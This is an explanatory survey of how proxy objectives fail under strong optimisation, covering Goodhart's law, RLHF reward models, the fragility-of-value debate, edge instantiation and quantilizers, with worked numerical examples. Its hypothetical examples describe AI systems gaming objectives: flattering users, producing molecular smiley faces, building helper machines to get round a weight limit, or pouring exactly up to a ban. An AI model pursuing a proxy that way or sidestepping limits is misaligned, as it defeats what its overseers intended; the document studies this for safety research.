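# How an imperfect specification of human values behaves under strong optimisation

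## Objectives, proxies and optimisation pressure

An optimiser is a process that selects outcomes by how well they score on an objective. A company that always chooses the plan with the highest projected profit is an optimiser, and so is the training procedure that adjusts a language model until its answers score highly. People have to supply the objective, but what they care about is usually too complex to measure or write down, so they supply something simpler. Schools track test scores in place of education, and governments track GDP in place of welfare. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives both examples, along with step counts for health and citation counts for good research.

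Such substitutes are useful and often indispensable. The worry is that, as the optimiser improves, it gets closer to the highest-scoring outcomes, and those may be ones where the substitute no longer matches what it stood for. The strongest form of this worry is the fragility of value, the thesis that strongly optimising even a slightly wrong version of human values would produce a future with almost no value.

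### Early statements

The best-known version of the worry comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets, according to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The economist Charles Goodhart drew a general lesson in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first to mention what is now called Goodhart's law.

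Goodhart's original statement is about statistical regularities, so it is narrower than the popular version, which warns against turning any measure into a target. The original also offers no mechanism, and Goodhart himself has described it as a throwaway joke based on limited observation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later separated four mechanisms behind it.

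Also in 1975, Steven Kerr made a related point about organisations. In an updated version of that article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) begins by observing that people and animals find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting whatever earns nothing. Neth's example of an academic department that wants good research and rewards the number of publications fits this pattern. At first both improve. But time is limited, and eventually the staff flood the journals with variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

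Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had raised the problem for machines fifteen years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt under a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. He warned that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to step in, they need to know beforehand that the purpose they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire", and not just something that resembles it. The warning is less pressing for a factory owner who can see the bottles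 piling up and halt the line, since he loses only a little money.

### True utility and its proxies

True utility is how good an outcome is by the full set of things people care about, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy is the objective that the optimiser uses in its place. The scale and zero point of utility are arbitrary. As Neth points out, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes nothing of substance in decision theory. The definition does assume that there is a right way to trade one good thing off against another, including one person's welfare against another's. Neth sets aside the problem of finding it, because proxies cause trouble even if somebody has solved that problem.

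Proxies can be wrong in different ways. A subset proxy includes only some of the attributes that matter, as when a hospital counts patients treated and ignores how they fare afterwards. A tradeoff proxy includes every attribute but weights them differently from how people would. A proxy may also track something that nobody values for its own sake but that has tended to accompany something people do value.

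A proxy can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst result available. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The table below lists the paper's four outcomes and adds a fifth, in which both trains wait.

| Outcome | True utility | Proxy |
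|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains wait at the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A controller that looks for the highest proxy score will crash the trains, even though the proxy would seem perfect to anyone who checked only the first four rows. The harm depends on where the error lies. If the designers had instead wrongly entered 0.0 for the second row, the controller would have sent both trains straight on and nobody would have noticed. And if the controller set its switches by tossing coins, errors in the proxy column would make no difference, because it would not be using the proxy to choose.

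### Three models of an optimiser

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outcomes for a high proxy score. Models of it describe how selection changes a starting distribution, which is the probability of each outcome before selection. For Cross and colleagues, an optimiser must meet three conditions. At zero power, it leaves the starting distribution unchanged. As its power increases, the average proxy score never falls. As its power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on outcomes with the highest possible proxy scores.

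In the simplest model, the optimiser finds the outcome with the highest proxy score and brings it about. This is the case in the table, and most of the early philosophical arguments assume it. The model cannot represent an optimiser that is only moderately strong.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outcomes at random from the starting distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Developers use it with language models, generating several answers to a question and showing the user only the top-scoring one. Suppose that in the railway case each draw has a one in a hundred chance of being a collision, and the other four outcomes share the remaining probability equally. A single draw gives an average true utility of 0.54. With ten draws the average rises to 0.80, because the optimiser usually finds the best safe outcome and draws a collision only about one time in ten. With a hundred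 draws the optimiser is more likely than not to draw a collision, which it always keeps because a collision has the highest proxy score, and average true utility falls to 0.33.

The third model is the Boltzmann rule, which has its name from statistical physics. It multiplies each outcome's starting probability by exp(k × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number k stands for the strength of optimisation. At k = 0 nothing changes, and as k grows, probability flows smoothly towards the top of the scale. From the same starting distribution, the railway case gives these figures:

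| k | Average proxy score | Average true utility | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 99.9% |

The proxy score rises throughout the table. True utility also rises at first, peaks when k is a little under 10, and then collapses. Going past that peak is called overoptimisation, and researchers have since measured curves of this shape in trained language models. Someone who stopped at k = 10 would have reason to call the proxy a success, and the proxy score alone would give them no sign that true utility falls beyond that point.

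### KL divergence as a common scale

The number of draws n and the strength k are on different scales, so their values cannot be compared directly. Researchers therefore usually report how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. If an outcome that began with one chance in a hundred becomes certain, it is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms.

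For best-of-n sampling the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16, log 16 is about 2.77 and 15/16 is about 0.94, so the formula gives about 1.84. With n = 1,000 it gives about 5.91, so taking about 60 times as many samples produces only about three times as much movement.

This formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula comes close to the true value when each output is so rare that the n samples seldom contain duplicates. That is a reasonable assumption for long passages of text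 but not for yes-or-no answers.

KL divergence is also used in training. Many methods for adjusting language models seek the behaviour that maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Developers add the penalty because a model that stays close to where it began tends to keep its abilities. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results. This is the Boltzmann rule with k equal to 1/β. Relaxing the penalty therefore raises k, although real training only approximates the exact solution. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction, so two models can move equally far from the same start and behave very differently.

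### How human judgements become a target

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way around this, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

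The reward model is usually itself a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. Its training rests on an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that people choose A is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A leads by one point and about 88 per cent if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores count, so a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

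Each stage of turning human judgements into a score introduces a gap between what matters and what the score measures. People judge under time pressure and according to instructions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. They also disagree, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling their choices does not recover a neutral human preference, since the resulting score also reflects whom the developers asked and how they combined the replies. The reward model then has to generalise from a finite set of comparisons to answers that no one has compared. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", and developers know this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language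 model and treats its output as a "proxy metric" for quality.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly replace the reward model with automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against a set of tests. This removes the labellers' biases where a reliable check exists. But the check is still a proxy wherever it covers less than people want. For example, a program can pass every test its developers thought of and still not do what its users need.

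### Wrong objectives and unpursued ones

If a reward model scores flattery highly and the chatbot trained on it flatters its users, the chatbot has done well at the wrong objective. A system can also fail when its objective is correct. The railway controller might have had a correct table and still crashed the trains because a sensor was faulty, or because training had given it a different aim from the one its designers scored. AI researchers often call a wrong objective a failure of outer alignment, and a system that acquires a different aim from the one it was trained on a failure of inner alignment.

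This section is about wrong objectives. In practice it can be hard to tell whether a system was given the wrong objective or learned a different one from the one it was given, because a trained system's goals cannot be read directly. Some of the mathematics applies in both cases. Cross and colleagues define one function for what humans value and another for whatever the agent values after training. Their results describe what happens when the agent optimises the second function, regardless of why it differs from the first.

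## The argument from wishes and the fragility of value (2007 to 2011)

The modern form of the argument began with *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an imaginary device he called the Outcome Pump. The device has no aims of its own and pursues exactly what its user enters, so if it produces a disaster, the objective must have been wrong.

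### The Outcome Pump

The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and then tosses a coin, they will see it land heads. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, the user will see a fair coin land tails 99 times as often as heads. The pump reweights outcomes as the Boltzmann rule does, but it uses each outcome's chance of escaping a reset as the weight instead of exp(k × score).

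In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump cannot process English, but it has scanners and can match patterns, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes. The blast kills her, but it meets the user's specification because it throws her body high into the air and far from the centre of the building.

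The probability of the explosion depends on how steeply the reset probability falls with the mother's distance from the building's centre. Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose that without the pump the mother has almost a 90 per cent chance of staying inside, 5 metres from the centre, a 10 per cent chance of being carried by a firefighter to a spot 30 metres away, and a one in 100,000 chance of being thrown 100 metres by an explosion. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to her distance, the chance of an explosion is about one in 7,500 and the chance of rescue by the firefighter rises to 40 per cent. If the chance of escaping a reset instead grows tenfold with every ten metres, the explosion is 99.9 per cent certain. The wish is the same in both cases, but the proportional rule leaves the mother with a 60 per cent chance of staying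 in the fire, which gives the user a strong reason to make the reset probability fall more steeply.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to be reset, which is meant to rule out outcomes that the user would regret. As the user reaches for the button, a flaming beam falls and kills them. The safeguard fails because it only rules out futures in which the button is pressed, and the user died before pressing it.

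One reader proposed reversing the default, so that the pump would reset unless a satisfied user typed a long password. The reader conceded that the pump might rewire the user's brain to hate the mother, but thought a proper rescue far more likely. This is a good answer for a yes-or-no condition, because the pump preserves the relative odds of the futures that meet it, and ordinary rescues are more common than freak brain changes. It fails if the user asks for as much satisfaction as possible, because the pump then favours whichever rare futures score highest.

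### How much a safe wish must contain

If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck instead. The user could forbid that too, but each prohibition adds a judgement about only one more path through time, and there are too many paths to list. The user also wants more than the mother's survival. A rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt, and a rescue that terrifies her is worse than a calm one. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die in the course of saving her, though it would be better if the dog lived.

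According to Yudkowsky, the original wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find abhorrent. He gives the example of some early biologists who expected that selection in favour of small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

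The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of its shortest complete description. Yudkowsky accepts that this length is finite for a person's judgements, since a brain is finite, but he denies that it is small. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" is short, but only a device that already contained the user's values could carry it out. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that his point was about how much information values contain, not about what a superintelligence could understand.

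The conclusion applies to a wish that must be safe whatever path the pump finds. A wish made to a weaker pump could specify less. A commenter named Eric objected that people develop technologies by trial and error and learn to control them as they do. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough pump could be used to wish for a more powerful one. Controls that worked while the pump was weaker than its user might then fail once it was stronger. This reply depends on a rapid gain in power. Without one, Eric's objection still holds for any mistake that people can survive and correct.

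### From complexity to fragility

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky moved from single wishes to the whole future. He claimed that unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards by which people revise their morals, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth." He said that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and did not attempt one. The argument can nevertheless be laid out in six premises, the last two of which he leaves mostly implicit:

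1. Valuable things come about because agents that value them act to create them.
2. A highly capable agent can have almost any goal, so capability alone does not give it human values.
3. Human values have many parts, and no short rule generates them all.
4. Some of these parts are so important that a future entirely without one of them is worth almost nothing, however well it does on the rest.
5. An agent that strongly optimises an objective lacking such a part will produce almost none of it.
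6. Agents of this kind decide what the future is like.

Premise 3 is the complexity of value, and premise 4 introduces fragility. Either can hold without the other. A ten-digit phone number is simple but fragile. As LessWrong's wiki entry *Complexity of value* points out, getting 90 per cent of the digits right does not connect a caller to someone 90 per cent similar to their friend. A photograph is complex but not fragile, since it takes millions of bits to store but remains recognisable if a twentieth of its pixels are wrong.

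The case for complexity usually starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A longer article, also called *Complexity of value*, explains why these values are hard to reduce to one another. Giving people a little more freedom often makes them happier, so an agent that cared only about happiness and had little power might promote freedom. With enough power, the same agent could create more happiness by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and it would no longer have a reason to promote freedom.

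The article also offers a counting argument that most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description. It puts the share that can be shortened to 990 bytes at under one in 1,024, which is very cautious, as the true figure is about one in 10²⁴. But this applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, which may follow simpler rules than their results suggest. The article allows that a short program might find human values by rerunning evolutionary history, but dismisses this as a practical method because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard whole species of thinking beings.

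Fragility is the further claim that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to specify worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. The article's example is a specification that covers everything about a good life except the need for somebody conscious to live it. The figures are illustrative, and nobody had measured such a loss.

In his conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky wrote that people who heard about the problem tended either to propose a simple design that they thought would be enough, which conflicts with premise 3, or to say that constraining an AI was unnecessary or undesirable. He thought the problem could be solved, but not simply, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

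### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind with every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would spend some effort looking for the best possible experience, then repeat the best one it finds until the end of time.

Suppose the mind has room for a million experiences. The best single experience rates 10, and a million different ones average 9. If the objective is the sum of the ratings, the mind repeats the best experience, because repetition scores 10 million and variety scores 9 million. But if people value an experience only the first time, repetition is worth 10 and variety is worth 9 million. Every individual rating was correct, but the objective combined them in the wrong way, and that error lost all but about a millionth of the value.

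The loss depends on how quickly repeats fall in value. If each repeat is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20, and the future is still almost worthless. But if every repeat is worth a tenth of the original, the million repetitions are worth about 1 million, or 11 per cent of the varied programme. One commenter rejected Yudkowsky's judgement of this future altogether.

Adding a simple term for novelty would not solve the problem. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky points out that people do not want to tire of breathing and do not mind that the laws of physics are the same every day. But they would tire of playing one level of a video game for ever, even if its pixels changed colour slightly each time. An objective that counted any difference as novelty could be satisfied by changing the colours.

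One objection is that boredom evolved because it was useful, so any successful mind should have it. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only while further search is likely to be worthwhile, then exploits what it has found. People also want novelty for its own sake. A commenter on the 2011 paper, also titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, replied that efficient optimisers do show boredom when most of the options are still unexplored. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's answer, since the behaviour ends when further search is no longer worthwhile. In the comments on the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky rated the chance of something like human boredom as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip maximiser, his stock example of an AI with a worthless goal. Another commenter complained that he gave few arguments for these ratings.

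Yudkowsky offered two more examples. In one, a mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and finding love without doing either. In the other, an unconscious machine makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, although he said he did not know whether such a machine was possible.

### Sums, products and missing attributes

Premise 4 is about how the parts of value combine. The table shows three attributes under three possible rules.

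| Levels of the three attributes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 5 | 25 | 500 | 5 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If value is the sum of the three attributes, removing one lowers the total by a third. Giving its resources to the other two, as in the last row, makes up the loss, so the argument fails for a plain sum of roughly equal parts. If value is a product or a minimum, removing one attribute eliminates all of it, and improving the others does not help.

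Value can be fragile without being a product of all its attributes. Yudkowsky says that only some losses would destroy all value, so it is enough if a few attributes are essential, meaning that the rest are worthless without them. Consciousness is plausibly essential, since it is hard to see what a pleasure is worth if nobody feels it, but humour is a much less plausible example. A sum of attributes can also be fragile if one attribute accounts for nearly all the attainable value, or if an attribute can go far below zero, as suffering might. Because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, calling a future worth "almost nothing" requires a benchmark. An empty universe is a natural choice for zero, with the best attainable future at the top of the scale.

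*On the fragility of values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the idea with a toy model. True utility U is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. The designers forget autonomy, and their AI maximises the minimum of the other 99. It never raises autonomy above zero, so U is zero.

The same post describes an error that does little damage. Suppose the AI maximises U + W, where W is an unwanted extra term that always lies between 0 and 1. Let x be the outcome that is best by U, and y the one the AI chooses. Because the AI preferred y,

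U(y) + W(y) ≥ U(x) + W(x),

and since W(x) and W(y) differ by at most 1, U(y) is at most 1 below U(x). If the good futures score in the thousands, nobody would notice. A bounded error is harmless only if it is small compared with the range of true utility. In the railway example the proxy was also off by 1, but that was the entire range.

The toy model also assumes that an AI not aiming at autonomy will produce none. A commenter noted that the modern economy produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. The reply was that this is unusual, because industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature. An attribute may well survive as a by-product if it helps with something the AI pursues, but premise 5 remains plausible for attributes that take resources to produce and are useless to the AI. Another commenter objected to the minimum rule because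 it would reject a thousandfold gain in 999 components if the remaining one fell by a thousandth of a per cent.

### One optimiser or many

A commenter on *Value is Fragile* agreed that relentless optimisation of an imprecise objective would probably make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over all others. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated whether one AI system could gain such an advantage, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

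Wei Dai, another commenter, listed values that other kinds of future might preserve. He expected that if a single AI took over, only the desire for power and resources would survive without special effort. He thought creatures in evolutionary competition would probably also value survival, reproduction and family. A reader replied that the number of surviving values does not matter if a critical one is lost, and that the critical ones might not help anyone compete. Others argued that human values could fail to be passed on even without a single dominant AI, for instance because of a badly designed change to human minds.

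Rivals would still weaken the conclusion if some of them kept human values in full. Suppose such agents control 5 per cent of all resources, the rest leave them alone, and value adds up across regions. The future then keeps about 5 per cent of its potential value, which is a huge loss but far from nothing. The claim that almost all value disappears therefore requires either a single dominant agent or rivals that all lack some essential part of human values.

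### Whose values, and are they coherent?

Hanson had read the whole series of posts and still rejected the conclusion. In the comments he asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values, or whether good values were unlikely only from now on. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because people judge it by the values it gave them. By the same reasoning, a successor with different values would think itself fortunate. The fragility argument is about how much of what humans care about survives, and does not depend on a standard that every mind would accept.

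Another objection was that Yudkowsky described what the "vast majority" of possible agents would do without saying how to count goals. Developers do not choose goals at random. When a different critic questioned his long chain of reasoning, Yudkowsky compared the problem to explaining why a random lottery ticket will not win, which he summarised as "big space, small target, poor aim". The comparison shows why good values are unlikely to arise by accident, but not that people who try to instil them will have poor aim.

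Hanson also thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected human values to keep changing too. *Value deathism*, a LessWrong post that quotes both, argues that a future optimised for other values is a real loss by present values, whether the change is sudden or gradual. A commenter there suggested that the two sides might be talking about different things, Hanson and Goertzel about the values of a particular culture, which have always changed, and Yudkowsky about a core that all human civilisations share. People may also want their values to change as they learn more, and Yudkowsky allows for this by including the standards by which people revise their morals.

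Wei Dai's most basic objection was that human values may not be consistent. He described a program that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of fixed scores can reproduce these choices, since A would have to score higher than itself. Another commenter replied that the scores could depend on which options were available. Wei Dai answered that we could learn nothing about rational choice from a theory flexible enough to fit any behaviour. If people's values contain such cycles, somebody must resolve them before there is any true utility for an AI to adopt, and different resolutions could favour very different futures.

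## Why the best-scoring outcome tends to be an extreme one (2012 to 2016)

An attribute that the objective leaves out can survive as a by-product, but over the next few years researchers explained why designers should not count on this. Maximising tends to push whatever the objective ignores to an extreme, so the best-scoring outcome will often look strange to the people who wrote the objective.

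### Variables the objective leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short contribution to the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system whose objective depends on only k of the n variables it controls. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

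Suppose a city has 10 million pounds for roads and parks, and the true utility of a budget is the two amounts, in millions, multiplied together. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. The city, however, tells its planning software to maximise spending on roads. Moving the first million from parks to roads does little harm, since 6 × 4 = 24. But because the objective counts only road spending, moving each remaining pound also raises the score, so the software stops only when parks get nothing and true utility is zero.

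How much harm this does depends on the starting point and on how low the neglected variable can go. In an example from Neth, true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, and each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. Resources limit the two to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can be negative. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both are about 3.32. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −10, an optimiser that counted only happiness would let it fall that far to raise happiness to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7.

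This argument, which theorists turned into a general theorem in 2020, requires the variables to compete for something. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with the story of Soviet factories judged by the number of nails they produced. Adding machines produces more nails of the same size, so the proxy does no harm. Switching to smaller moulds also produces more nails, but if the factory keeps shrinking them, they become useless. Even shrinking them would help at first if the factory had been making nails too big to use. But organisations usually adopt improvements that have no downside as soon as they notice them, so the changes still available to an optimiser are mostly tradeoffs.

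If the objective is a weighted sum and the limits form a closed region with straight sides, the fundamental theorem of linear programming guarantees that a best solution lies at an extreme point, a corner of that region. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this theorem and adds that many other problems are similar enough to behave the same way. That broader claim is a rule of thumb with clear exceptions. For example, a thermostat does best in the middle of its scale. But its objective covers only the temperature, so the fuel bill has no limit. An extreme solution is also not necessarily bad, since the outcome with the highest true utility may lie at a corner.

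Russell also describes the variables as if the system could set them freely. In practice, a system can reach only some states from where it starts. A weak optimiser may therefore produce ordinary outcomes until it becomes capable enough to reach extreme ones.

### Smiling faces

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For example, an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins.

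Edge instantiation is a more specific claim about unintended solutions, namely that the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme of the solution space that looks strange to people. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, presents this as a hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that most simple patches will fail, but not that the problem is insoluble.

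Its main example comes from a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. In a message quoted in Hibbard's email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal with vast numbers of "tiny little micromachined mannequins". He later changed the mannequins in the example to molecular smiley faces.

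The figures are small because smaller ones use less matter, so more of them can be made. A tonne of matter makes 20 smiling figures if each weighs 50 kilograms, and a trillion if each weighs a microgram. An objective that counts smiles and ignores size is therefore maximised by making the smallest object that still counts as a smile. This is worse than ordinary ambiguity, because an AI that picked at random from everything that could count as a smile might surprise its designers, but one that maximises the number will reliably pick the tiniest.

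In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. In a separate response, he said that he had moved beyond the 2001 proposal and that critics should address his newer ideas.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is easier than knowing which of them should count. An AI trained on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats has never seen a molecular smiley face, so its training data fit both a concept of smiling that includes the smiley face and one that excludes it. People find the right answer obvious because they already know what they want the AI to do.

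Hibbard might still be right that a capable learner would acquire the human concept, and Yudkowsky grants this in his second argument. An AI with a perfect concept of a human smile would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. With enough power, it could remove someone's face, wire it into a smile and make copies. Better recognition changes which extreme the AI chooses, but the objective still omits the person who is smiling. In 2004 Hibbard had revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would correct the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then mass-produce whatever it classed as an expression of agreement.

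### The cauldron and its patches

Both of Yudkowsky's arguments assume that more smiles always score higher, so an obvious remedy is to ask for a limited amount. Arbital applies this remedy to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The user tells an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and the AI floods the workshop. In the simplest version, the score rises with the amount of water in continuous contact with the inside of the cauldron. Floodwater counts towards that amount, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

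The user forbids the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The task is still possible, because it takes four ten-litre buckets of water, which weigh about 40 kilograms. But the AI uses the material it may move to build a small machine, which builds more machines, and together they flood the workshop. The limit covers only what the AI moves itself. A broader limit would need a definition of everything the AI causes, which is much harder to write than a weight limit.

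The score is now 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But the AI cannot be certain of success, and it maximises the expected score, which here equals the probability of success. If pouring four buckets works with probability 0.999, and a team of machines that keeps refilling the cauldron raises this to 0.9999, the AI builds the machines. *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* applies the same reasoning to a more extreme case, in which an AI might take over the galaxy, find the spot least exposed to astronomical events and build a megastructure there to keep a glass full of water.

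The gain from the machines is only 0.0009. If the user subtracted 0.001 from the AI's score for each machine, pouring four buckets would be the better plan. But this penalty would discourage only the machines, and the AI could look for another way to gain the extra certainty. Arbital describes the general solution, a penalty on every large effect that people would consider important, as an open problem.

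**An expected-utility satisficer** accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop is no longer better than pouring four buckets, but it is still acceptable. The outcome therefore depends on how the AI comes up with plans. If one of its search routines favours plans that take up little disk space, and the flood is simpler to describe, the routine may propose the flood, which will pass the final check. The AI might also find that the easiest way to reach 0.999 is to build another AI that maximises the expected score.

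This last objection is weaker than the objections to the weight limit and the 0-or-1 target. An extreme plan is the AI's best option under those two patches, whereas the satisficer is only allowed to choose one, and an ordinary search might well find the four buckets first. Arbital's view that some stage of the process is likely to push towards an extreme is a prediction about how advanced systems will be built. It would be wrong for a system in which no stage searches hard.

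### Why a ban produces the nearest permitted neighbour

When the user of the Outcome Pump forbade explosions, the mother fell out of a window instead. Arbital calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. The solutions most similar to a high-scoring one share most of the features that made it score highly. Suppose an AI's score is the number of buckets it pours. If its designers respond to a flood of 4,000 buckets by banning anything over 1,000, it will pour exactly 1,000 rather than go back to four.

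A single ban can be enough when there are few options. In the railway example, banning the collision leaves four outcomes that the proxy scores correctly, and the controller sends both trains straight on. A ban can also work if it removes the feature that made the bad solutions attractive. Patching is much less reliable when there are many options and the designers know only about the failures they have seen, especially since people cannot imagine every strategy open to a more capable agent. A patch that works on a weak AI may also fail on a stronger one, like the controls on the Outcome Pump.

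The entry discusses three main ways to avoid the problem. Designers could write an objective that covers everything people care about, though the complexity of value makes this hard. They could also build an AI that avoids large effects, or one that optimises less strongly at every stage of its thinking.

### Quantilizers

Optimising less is an old idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, follows the economist Herbert Simon's 1956 work in defining a satisficer as an agent that takes the first action that exceeds some threshold. But the threshold does not control which of the acceptable actions the agent takes, so the flood could pass the 0.999 threshold.

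Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact method in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a person might do in the same situation, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected utility under the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random in proportion to their original probabilities. The quantilizer imitates the person at q = 100%, chooses from the top-ranked 1% of what the person might do at q = 1%, and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

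Discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. This gives a bound that holds for any kind of harm, provided the cost of an action is never negative:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

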